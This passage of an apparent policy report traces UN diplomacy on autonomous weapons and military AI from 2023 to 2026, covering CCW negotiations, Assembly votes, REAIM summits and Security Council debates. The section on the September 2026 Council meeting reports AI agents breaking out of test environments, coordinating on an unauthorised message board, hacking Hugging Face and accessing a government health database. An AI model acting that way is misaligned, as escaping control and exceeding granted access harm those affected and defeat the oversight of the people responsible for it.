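| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support for the resolutions has hardly changed in four years. The important change was that the United States voted for the first two and then, after Donald Trump returned to office, against the next two. It also reversed its position on climate and security in the Council over the same period.

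These majorities are also partly due to careful wording. In the 2026 draft, quoted in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), states called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". An instrument may be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so a vote in favour did not commit a government to binding rules. Counts of the states that want a treaty are lower. Løvold gives 130, while the Stop Killer Robots coalition recorded 98 states at the November conference that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one.

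### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee handling the subject, had suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. Both proposals were only for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and neither specified which weapons to ban.

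Russia objected to the conference's agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates spent the week in informal talks to get around the Russian veto. The United States then proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

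At first, a clear majority of states backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted one within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank over the last two days.

| Time | What the text on the table would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
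| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The last change removed the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia had reportedly objected to both. Delegates said informally that its chief negotiator claimed he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. The chair announced the deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

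Russia did most of the open blocking. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a hybrid of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol. The seven sponsors therefore faced reluctance from their own partners as well as from Russia, and the United States could still have refused if Russia had given way.

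In the final hours of the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions. A Brazilian diplomat said they did so because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

Under the remaining mandate, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument. It will then recommend whether this should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which allowed the experts to write only the elements of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can each use the consensus rule to block first the content and then the legal form.

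Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed it, though she spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Some reports, such as the Associated Press story *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by KSL, described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for starting negotiations. In the *New Agenda for Peace* he had asked for a finished treaty by then, so states missed his target by more than those reports suggest.

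After thirteen years, states have met formally on autonomous weapons and agreed on a text, but they have taken on no binding duty specific to these weapons. The expert group has met since 2016, but it continues only because the parties keep renewing its mandate, whereas the forum for ICT security is permanent.

### Whether the General Assembly could take over

Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules will have to look outside the CCW. Willing governments did this when consensus failed on landmines in the 1990s and on cluster munitions ten years later, negotiating their own treaties through the Ottawa Process and the Oslo Process respectively. Rauf thought that an Oslo Process for autonomous weapons would depend on whether the talks in 2027 and 2028 produced anything and, if they did not, on whether the majority had the will to act.

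States can also pursue a treaty inside the UN through the General Assembly, which can adopt one by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. In 2016 the Assembly also called a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The conference met the following year without any of the nuclear-armed states, and 122 states adopted the treaty.

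With 163 votes, the supporters of negotiations could easily call such a conference on autonomous weapons, but by early December 2026 they had not tried. In the October resolution they left the work to the CCW, and the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. In the Security Council on 24 November, Guterres repeated his call for urgent treaty talks, according to *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026).

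Governments also disagree about the value of a treaty without the main military powers. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Supporters say both treaties still made the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. That effect is weaker when a government fears invasion. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Autonomous drones may well be more useful to these five countries than mines. A treaty negotiated in the General Assembly would bind the states that joined, but some of the states most likely to use the weapons would either stay out or be ready to withdraw.

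### Dignity and defence

Campaigners and many governments discuss autonomous weapons in terms of dignity, accountability and the laws of war, which support different rules. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm decide on life and death was "a moral red line" and that better technology could not fix the problem. If she is right, an autonomous weapon would wrong the soldiers it killed even if it never mistook a civilian for a soldier, and states should ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC has recommended such a ban since 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough.

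An argument based on the laws of war depends more on how the weapon performs. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians and may not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A weapon that met these standards reliably in an empty stretch of sea might fail them in a town, so this argument supports limiting where, when and against what it may operate. A court can judge a commander only if the commander knew roughly what the weapon would do, so accountability requires training, records of each attack and someone with the power to stop it. The two-tier draft combines all three concerns.

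The major military powers speak mainly of defence. Russia argued in a 2024 working paper, which it cited again in November 2026, that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation", according to Deen. In October 2026, a month before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Autonomy has a specific military use in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that can finish an attack without its pilot is much harder to stop.

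A government that approaches autonomous weapons mainly as a matter of national defence will ask whether a rule leaves it weaker than a rival who may cheat. It will prefer measures it controls, such as legal reviews by its own lawyers, military directives and voluntary guidelines, and it will spend more on its own autonomous systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but lets American officials decide what is appropriate.

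In the disarmament forums, the states that oppose new rules rely on the language of security, whereas opponents of the climate resolution wanted to keep it away from their subject. The reliance on security language fits Wæver's original account of security as a claim to special rights. Campaigners for new rules also describe a threat, and according to KSL, Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups have presented the issue in existential terms. But their referent object is civilians or humanity, which have no defence ministry of their own to represent them.

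Public opinion seems to be with the campaigners. A survey published in October 2026 found that 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, and people readily support a treaty in general when nobody mentions its drawbacks. In Roe's terms, the campaigners have won moral support from the public and formal support in the Assembly, but in Geneva they need the formal consent of each of 128 governments.

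### Banning the weapons before they spread

The case for acting now is that a government is unlikely to give up a weapon once its army has bought it, trained soldiers with it and planned the country's defence around it. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them widely. In June 2026 the ICRC's *Advocacy paper* (2026) presented the November conference as a key opportunity to prevent unacceptable autonomous weapons in the same way.

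It is uncertain how much time remains before autonomous weapons become common. The drones that have killed so many civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza are mostly semi-autonomous and controlled remotely by a person. According to NPR, the UN attributes 80 per cent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, but that figure covers all drones, not just autonomous ones. Activists say that weapons that can strike independently have appeared in a few places but are not yet widely used. In August 2026 *The New York Times* reported civilian deaths in Ukraine from drones that used AI to attack autonomously. A ban agreed in 2028 might therefore come after such weapons had become common in at least one war.

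Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute adds that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy to buy or build, even for criminal groups. This makes the danger more urgent but also weakens the case for a treaty, because criminal groups would not be party to it. States would also have to control components or punish private makers, much as resolution 1540 requires for weapons of mass destruction.

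Russia and others reply that existing law is sufficient. Whatever weapon they use, armies must already distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to check whether using a new weapon would break the law. The United States is not a party but also carries out such reviews, and it has long argued that smarter weapons could reduce civilian deaths by being more precise.

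Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. But the general rules do not specify how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision, and two armies could review the same drone in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. The law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks when states wrote special rules on landmines, which they did because the general prohibition had not protected farmers and other civilians from mines. The blinding lasers protocol likewise supplemented an older rule against unnecessary suffering. These precedents suggest that states add specific rules when they want them, and seldom hold back because existing law is sufficient. Armies could do without blinding lasers fairly easily, but few think they could give up autonomous drones as easily.

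A more technical objection is that nobody could verify a ban. A drone that needs its pilot's approval for each attack may look the same as one that does not, and its owner could turn one into the other by changing the software. Checking for this would be much harder than counting missiles or weighing plutonium, because inspectors would have to read the code of a weapon that the owner wanted to keep secret, and could not be sure that the same code would run in wartime.

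Supporters of a ban can point out that the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. Humanitarian treaties often work through military manuals, procurement rules and the fear of exposure, and investigators can sometimes recover a weapon after an attack and examine its electronics. States could also choose rules that leave traces, such as requiring armies to record who authorised each attack. None of this would reassure a government that expected its enemy to cheat in a major war and gain a decisive advantage. The verification objection is therefore stronger for weapons that would give a cheating state a larger advantage. That advantage may be small enough for states to accept a ban without verification on weapons that hunt people in towns. Most states already accept a good deal of autonomy in weapons that defend ships against incoming missiles, because a human would be too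 slow.

### Military AI beyond weapons

Most military uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence, suggesting targets, planning supplies and detecting cyberattacks, do not involve a machine that fires by itself. A system that recommends a thousand targets a day to officers who have a few seconds for each may cause as much harm as an autonomous weapon, but the CCW's experts would not discuss it because a human formally decides whether to strike.

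The Netherlands and South Korea brought the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. The vote was 159 to two (Russia and North Korea), with five abstentions. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to retirement. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and dangers of military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons.

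Guterres published the result, report A/80/78, in June 2025. Governments saw many possible benefits, such as better information for commanders, more precise attacks, quicker mine clearance and help in verifying arms control agreements. They also listed many dangers. Faster decisions could accidentally escalate a crisis, biased data could lead a system to misidentify people, and officers could trust a machine's advice too readily. Several governments feared an arms race or the spread of the technology to armed groups.

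The governments disagreed more about what to do next. Some wanted a dedicated UN process, while others favoured voluntary norms and exchanges of good practice. Russia considered existing law adequate and warned against creating forums that would compete with the CCW's expert group, an argument very similar to the one it makes for keeping cyber threats out of the Security Council. China has held since 2021 that states should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage, a principle fairly clearly aimed at the United States. Guterres encouraged states to begin a dedicated and inclusive process.

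In a follow-up resolution in late 2025, the General Assembly took a modest step by arranging informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026, where governments can compare views without negotiating a text. The talks on ICT security, like those on military AI, began with a request for views, and they took 28 years to produce a permanent forum. Military AI has no norms comparable to the eleven on cyber behaviour, although many armies already use the technology.

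The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has meanwhile set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which had been running for six months when the institute reviewed its progress in November 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026). The centre's work includes an annual conference on AI, security and ethics, an online collection of policies, and a round table that brings governments together with companies and researchers. It is also developing a framework for responsible behaviour by companies that make military AI. This work fills a gap in the Assembly's process, since private firms build much of the technology but only states can vote. SIPRI and Germany discussed the same problem with officials from the ICRC and the Kenyan armed forces at an event during the First Committee's October session (SIPRI, 2026). Like the Climate Security Mechanism, the centre can supply analysis and training but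 cannot oblige a government or a company to use them.

### AI in nuclear command

Launching nuclear weapons is perhaps the one military use of AI that almost every government rejects in principle. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in Lima that humans should keep this control.

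The General Assembly was more divided on the subject a year later. In a resolution led by Mexico, non-nuclear states called for human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI. The First Committee approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, a much smaller majority than for the resolutions on autonomous weapons or military AI. Russia and the United States voted against it.

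The opposition is easier to understand given the range of these systems, which include the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the software that combines their data and the links that carry orders. A president deciding whether to launch may have ten minutes and only a machine's summary to go by. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. An AI system filtering such warnings might also have classified it as false, or might have reported it as almost certainly real. Human control over the launch order does not remove this danger. Extending that control to every earlier step would require nuclear powers to discuss their most secret systems, which they are reluctant to do in a forum where states without nuclear weapons have the majority.

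SIPRI and Sweden brought together officials and scientists in New York on 14 October 2026 to consider which military uses of AI were most likely to cause nuclear escalation, and whether these called for new measures or changes to existing ones. The most dangerous use might be outside nuclear command. For example, an AI system that found hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers could make a nuclear power fear losing its ability to retaliate, even if that power kept AI out of its own forces.

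### The REAIM summits

Some governments have addressed military AI outside the UN, in forums where no state has a veto and any state can decline to sign. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a short call to action. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

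The United States used the occasion to launch its own political declaration, which nearly 60 states eventually endorsed. They made a non-binding commitment to review the legality of military AI, test it properly, train its users and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The first version also promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States left that promise out of the version that other states joined that November.

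About 60 countries made a similar promise at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, when they endorsed its "Blueprint for Action". The blueprint was more detailed than the call to action and included human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States accepted it, but China, which sent a delegation, did not.

At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a statement of 20 principles, Reuters reported. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. China and the United States declined to sign. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible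 limits but does not want to restrict itself while its rivals advance.

The principles would have required little. Signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and promoted clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. This is the politics of risk in Corry's sense, and armies that want dependable equipment have their own reasons to take most of these measures. The United States had accepted similar commitments in 2023 and 2024, so its refusal in 2026 is hard to explain by the burden they would impose. It seems more likely to reflect an unwillingness to accept joint statements of this kind, which the Trump administration also showed in UN votes.

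Because no state had a veto, the organisers could publish a text that its supporters meant, but they lost the backing of the two countries with the largest military budgets, one after the other. The great powers stayed in the CCW talks, and to keep them there the other states accepted a mandate that omits the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions".

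## AI and other new technologies in the Security Council, 2023 to 2026

Russia and the United States could weaken the Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons because states there decide by consensus. In the Security Council, no permanent member can veto a discussion. Since July 2023, presidents, foreign ministers and the heads of AI companies have spoken to the Council about AI, but it has adopted no binding text on the subject and has never found that AI threatens the peace.

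| Date | Main meetings on AI and related science | Council president |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Briefing on AI | United Kingdom |
| October 2024 | Briefing on scientific developments | Switzerland |
| December 2024 | Briefing on AI | United States |
| September 2025 | Open debate on AI | South Korea |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue on practical uses of AI | France |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models | France |
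| 24 November 2026 | Open debate on conflict resolution and new technology | Latvia |

### The British briefing and the Swiss statement

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, chaired the first of these meetings. He said AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Britain was about to host the first international summit on AI safety, so the meeting also supported its claim to a leading role. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to monitor AI and administer any rules states agreed on. China said AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

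Brazil, then an elected member of the Council, cautioned against over-securitising AI and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Diplomats seldom use the scholarly term "securitise", but Brazil used it much as China's ambassador had in the 2021 climate debate, to argue that the Council should not take over a mostly civilian subject.

Council members continued to meet informally. In December 2023 Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an Arria-formula meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Switzerland held another in May 2024 on how AI could help peace operations.

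Switzerland also obtained the Council's only statement on science and technology as a subject in its own right. It held the presidency in October 2024, near the end of its two-year term, and all fifteen members agreed to a presidential statement after a briefing it had organised. The main commitment, as the Swiss delegate later summarised it in the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), was to take more systematic account of scientific advances that could affect peace and security. In 2021 members had called technology a potential "force multiplier" for UN peacekeeping, as Global Issues notes, but this was about equipping missions.

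The United States, Russia and China could all accept the 2024 statement because it covered science in general and committed them only to paying attention. Members did not set up regular reports to help them do this, and the Council still receives none on technology.

### The American briefing of December 2024

Two months later Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, chaired the second formal meeting on AI. Among other dangers, Guterres warned that cyberattacks using AI could paralyse a country's essential services, that deepfakes could set off diplomatic crises, and that data centres were adding to competition for energy, water and minerals. He was particularly alarmed by the prospect of linking AI to nuclear weapons. He asked governments to set up the UN's planned scientific panel and global dialogue on AI quickly, and repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

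Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was much less worried. He saw "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk" and said that existing systems could not really reason or plan. The break-in that the Council discussed in September 2026 shows how quickly his description of AI's limits became outdated. He also asked governments not to hinder open-source models, which Meta was giving away at the time. The other scientist to speak, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, proposed an international research institute and more public investment to keep a few companies and countries from controlling the technology.

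Blinken argued that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and now had to adapt to AI. He warned that a malfunctioning weapon could start a conflict by accident. He wanted members to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". This was an ambitious role for the Council, where the United States had a veto.

Other members had different concerns. Guyana's ambassador spoke of civilians under surveillance and attack by drones, and of weapons that choose their own targets. Algeria's ambassador thought the sovereignty of poorer countries was at risk and called for a binding framework against unlawful military uses of AI. South Korea's ambassador raised the possibility of "AI being out of human control", as well as people misusing it. Ecuador's foreign minister feared that terrorists and criminals would get hold of the technology.

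The meeting ended without an agreed text. Members had named so many different dangers that it is hard to see what a single text would have covered. For example, a resolution to protect civilians from AI-guided weapons would have little in common with one to give African states more computing power.

### South Korea's open debate

President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired the third formal meeting, on 24 September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the questions South Korea had put to members beforehand, including which misuses of AI posed the most immediate risks and how the Council could use its existing tools and mandates against them. Lee recalled that nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute.

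Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, gave the Council its most detailed warning so far. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. He said nobody knew how to make such systems reliably follow instructions, so they might permanently escape human control. He thought governments had to plan for this even if it was unlikely. He also asked for research into how to verify agreements, because countries that distrust one another will not rely on an agreement they cannot check.

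Many of the political leaders spoke about wars already under way. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* quotes Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, saying that Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine had become "testing grounds" for military technology. Pakistan's defence minister raised the danger to nuclear stability. According to him, that year's fighting between India and Pakistan was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. In his view, AI makes it easier to start a war and leaves diplomats less time to stop one.

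Poland's president wanted the Council to lead in writing and enforcing rules for AI in armed conflict. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework. The American delegate replied that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He also described concern about "so-called 'existential risks'", which Bengio had raised earlier in the meeting, as an obstacle to progress.

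Before the debate, Security Council Report found that most members broadly agreed on the dangers and benefits of AI but disagreed about the Council's role. The debate did not resolve this disagreement, and the Council again produced no text. On 31 December 2025, the last day of its Council term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. According to the Stimson Center, the four promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's responsibilities but avoided taking a position on who should govern the technology.

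The Stimson Center welcomed this ambiguity because it could keep the subject open without a dispute over jurisdiction. But the only signatories were the Council's four European Union members that year. Neither Britain nor South Korea signed, although each had chaired a meeting on AI.

### AI companies at the Council in September 2026

Security Council members discussed AI twice in September 2026, when France held the presidency. The first discussion was an informal interactive dialogue, a private meeting without an official record. It dealt with practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

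The second meeting, on 23 September, was about the most advanced AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the first Council meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. These risks no longer seemed remote after July, when a large group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their test environments. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

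Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the Council. Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, also spoke. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Bengio told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

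What they asked for was much more modest, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could warn one another of new vulnerabilities.
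- Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to test models and verify compliance.

The speakers spoke of threats but asked for measures that Corry would call risk management. None of them requires sanctions, force or a finding under Article 39. States could adopt most of them without the Council, and resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention already cover much of the conduct in Amodei's example.

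The executives also had their own interests. Common standards would bind their competitors, and Altman's company was responsible for the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. But he told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

France argued that AI belonged on the Council's agenda because it gives more people access to knowledge they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This was a careful choice of argument, since members have treated the spread of such weapons as a threat to the peace for decades. The argument works less well for the loss of human control over AI, where there may be no attacker for the Council to name.

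*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese report for Xinhua, summarises the governments' replies. The French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said that AI's abilities should not grow faster than people's capacity to understand and control the risks. He asked states to write rules together at the UN and set up a global system of governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

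### Shipping, conflict resolution and the technologies left out

Council members discussed technology twice more that autumn. On 29 October, under the presidency of Greece, a major shipping nation, they debated how cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks endanger sea lanes and how new technology could protect them, Global Issues reported. Such a debate is easier to hold than one on AI in general because the Council already deals with attacks on ships.

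The open debate of 24 November was broader. Guterres had just called for AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). In the debate, he warned of AI-assisted targeting and of falsehoods that make peace talks harder. He argued that warring parties cannot make peace if they cannot agree on what is real. He asked governments to agree on minimum requirements for frontier AI and common methods of checking its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he demanded that AI companies answer for their products, as the aviation and medical industries do.

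Other new technologies have received far less attention than AI. In December 2024 Guterres devoted one sentence to quantum computing, warning that "quantum AI systems could breach the strongest defences". Guyana's ambassador mentioned it only when she quoted an earlier policy brief of his. Delegates at the Global Mechanism on ICT security have discussed it in more practical terms. Neurotechnology, which records or alters brain activity, has hardly come up in the Council, although it could one day be used to interrogate prisoners or keep soldiers alert.

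This is understandable, because armies and hackers are already using AI. But it means Council members tend to notice a technology after it has caused harm, as they did with drones. That habit is particularly risky with quantum computing, because replacing encryption takes years and an attacker can copy secret files now and decrypt them later.

### What the main powers want

The United States has changed its position more than any other permanent member. In December 2024 Blinken wanted the Council to help enforce norms, but nine months later his successors rejected international control altogether. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day Kratsios told the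 Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

American commercial interests changed much less over the same period, since many of the leading AI companies were American throughout. Blinken's approach had suited those companies too. He relied on voluntary commitments that the US government had obtained from them and that the Group of Seven had expanded into a code of conduct. The Biden administration expected to shape the rules, whereas the Trump administration sees international rules mainly as a constraint on American companies. It still reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents in September 2026. That deal, which the Center on International Cooperation mentions, gives the UN no authority.

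Russia has been more consistent. In December 2024 its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that it was not "the appropriate platform" for discussing AI, because the subject was global and only some countries sat on the Council. He said specialised forums already dealt with military AI, and it was too early to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use it. He also accused the United States of preaching fair competition while blacklisting Russian technology companies, including the facial-recognition firm NtechLab.

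Nebenzia's argument about membership would be more persuasive if Russia supported rules in the forums it prefers. In Geneva, where all parties to the weapons convention have an equal say, Russia did more than any other state to prevent negotiations. It is fighting a war in which autonomous drones are increasingly useful, so it has an interest in avoiding limits on them in any forum.

By September 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador was telling the Council that human control over AI came first, but that each state should decide on its own controls. Neither Russia nor the United States would let an international body overrule it, though their reasons differ. Russia wants control to stay with national governments and international talks to proceed only by consensus, while the United States wants to leave its companies free to innovate.

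China questioned the Security Council's expertise in debates on climate change and cyber threats, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, raised no such objection to discussing AI in December 2024. He said the UN should be "the main channel for global AI governance" and asked for clear guidelines, risk assessments and more say for developing countries. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

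Fu's complaint about "small enclaves with high walls" helps to explain this attitude. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese diplomats object when governments stretch the idea of national security to justify such barriers. A UN process would give China many potential allies among developing countries, and it has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI training and infrastructure for them. China is more cautious about specific military commitments. It endorsed the first REAIM summit's call to action but neither of the texts that followed.

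### Supporters of a larger role and their critics

States that want regular reports and briefings on AI argue that the Council cannot follow a fast-moving technology if it meets only when an interested member holds the presidency. Switzerland made this argument in December 2024 and added that several Council members were among the leading developers of AI and so had a special responsibility. Regular meetings give small countries with no leading AI company a rare chance to question countries that have one.

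France's interests are more mixed. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and AI models and be able to check the systems it uses. He also accepted that there was a global race to build frontier AI. Oversight would help France examine American and Chinese models, but France also wants to build its own, which may limit the rules it will accept.

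Britain has become more worried about AI since 2024. At the American briefing that year, its delegate called for an optimistic approach and spent much of his speech on opportunities, including £58 million for AI research in six African countries. By September 2026 its foreign secretary was stressing safety, openness by AI companies and better protection against accidents. The change is probably due more to that summer's incidents than to anything said in the Council.

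African members have put more emphasis on exclusion. In the 2025 debate, Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's population but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He did not want the continent to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled earlier inventions, such as gunpowder, that others had used against Africans.

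The Council can do little about any of this. It does not build data centres or approve the UN's budget, and a finding that AI threatens the peace would not give Sierra Leone access to chips. These speeches therefore strengthen Brazil's argument from 2023. If the Council became the main forum for AI, development would probably come second to weapons and terrorism, and the five permanent members would decide what counted as progress. But the Council has not taken the subject away from the General Assembly, which created the scientific panel and the global dialogue while the Council was still debating its role.

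### The technology expert group

Global Issues reported that Council members held the first meeting of an informal expert group on technology, peace and security on 18 November 2026, six days before the open debate. Security Council Report had recommended such a group earlier that year. Like the informal expert group on climate and security, it is not formally a Council body, so it needs no resolution or mandate renewal that a permanent member could block, though a permanent member can decline to attend.

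In exchange for this freedom, the group has no powers. It cannot adopt a text in the Council's name, order a report from the Secretary-General or make a company answer questions. It can invite engineers, scientists and UN staff to explain a problem before members discuss a country or renew a mission's mandate. Abyei, a territory that both Sudan and South Sudan claim, would be a suitable place to start, because UN peacekeepers there have had to patrol near the site of a drone attack. A session on detecting drones could lead to a practical request in the mission's next mandate, even if members have not settled whether the Council should govern AI.

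The Council's changing membership is a more immediate problem. Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026, when the group will have existed for six weeks. France will then be the only one of the four states behind the joint statement on AI still on the Council. The climate group has survived such changes, but it could not stop the United States from removing climate language from the South Sudan mandate.

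### Proposals to reform the Council's practice

The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council is aware of AI but badly organised to deal with it. It identifies five gaps:

- Members have no structured access to technical expertise.
- They consider AI only now and then when they discuss particular countries.
- Existing procedures struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI.
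- Members have hardly considered when the use of AI might amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- The Council has been slower than the rest of the UN to use AI in its own work.

The expert group could help fill the gaps in the Council's expertise and in its discussions of particular countries. Establishing responsibility is harder, as the Council's discussion of cyberattacks on Georgia showed. Only the full Council can make a finding under Article 39.

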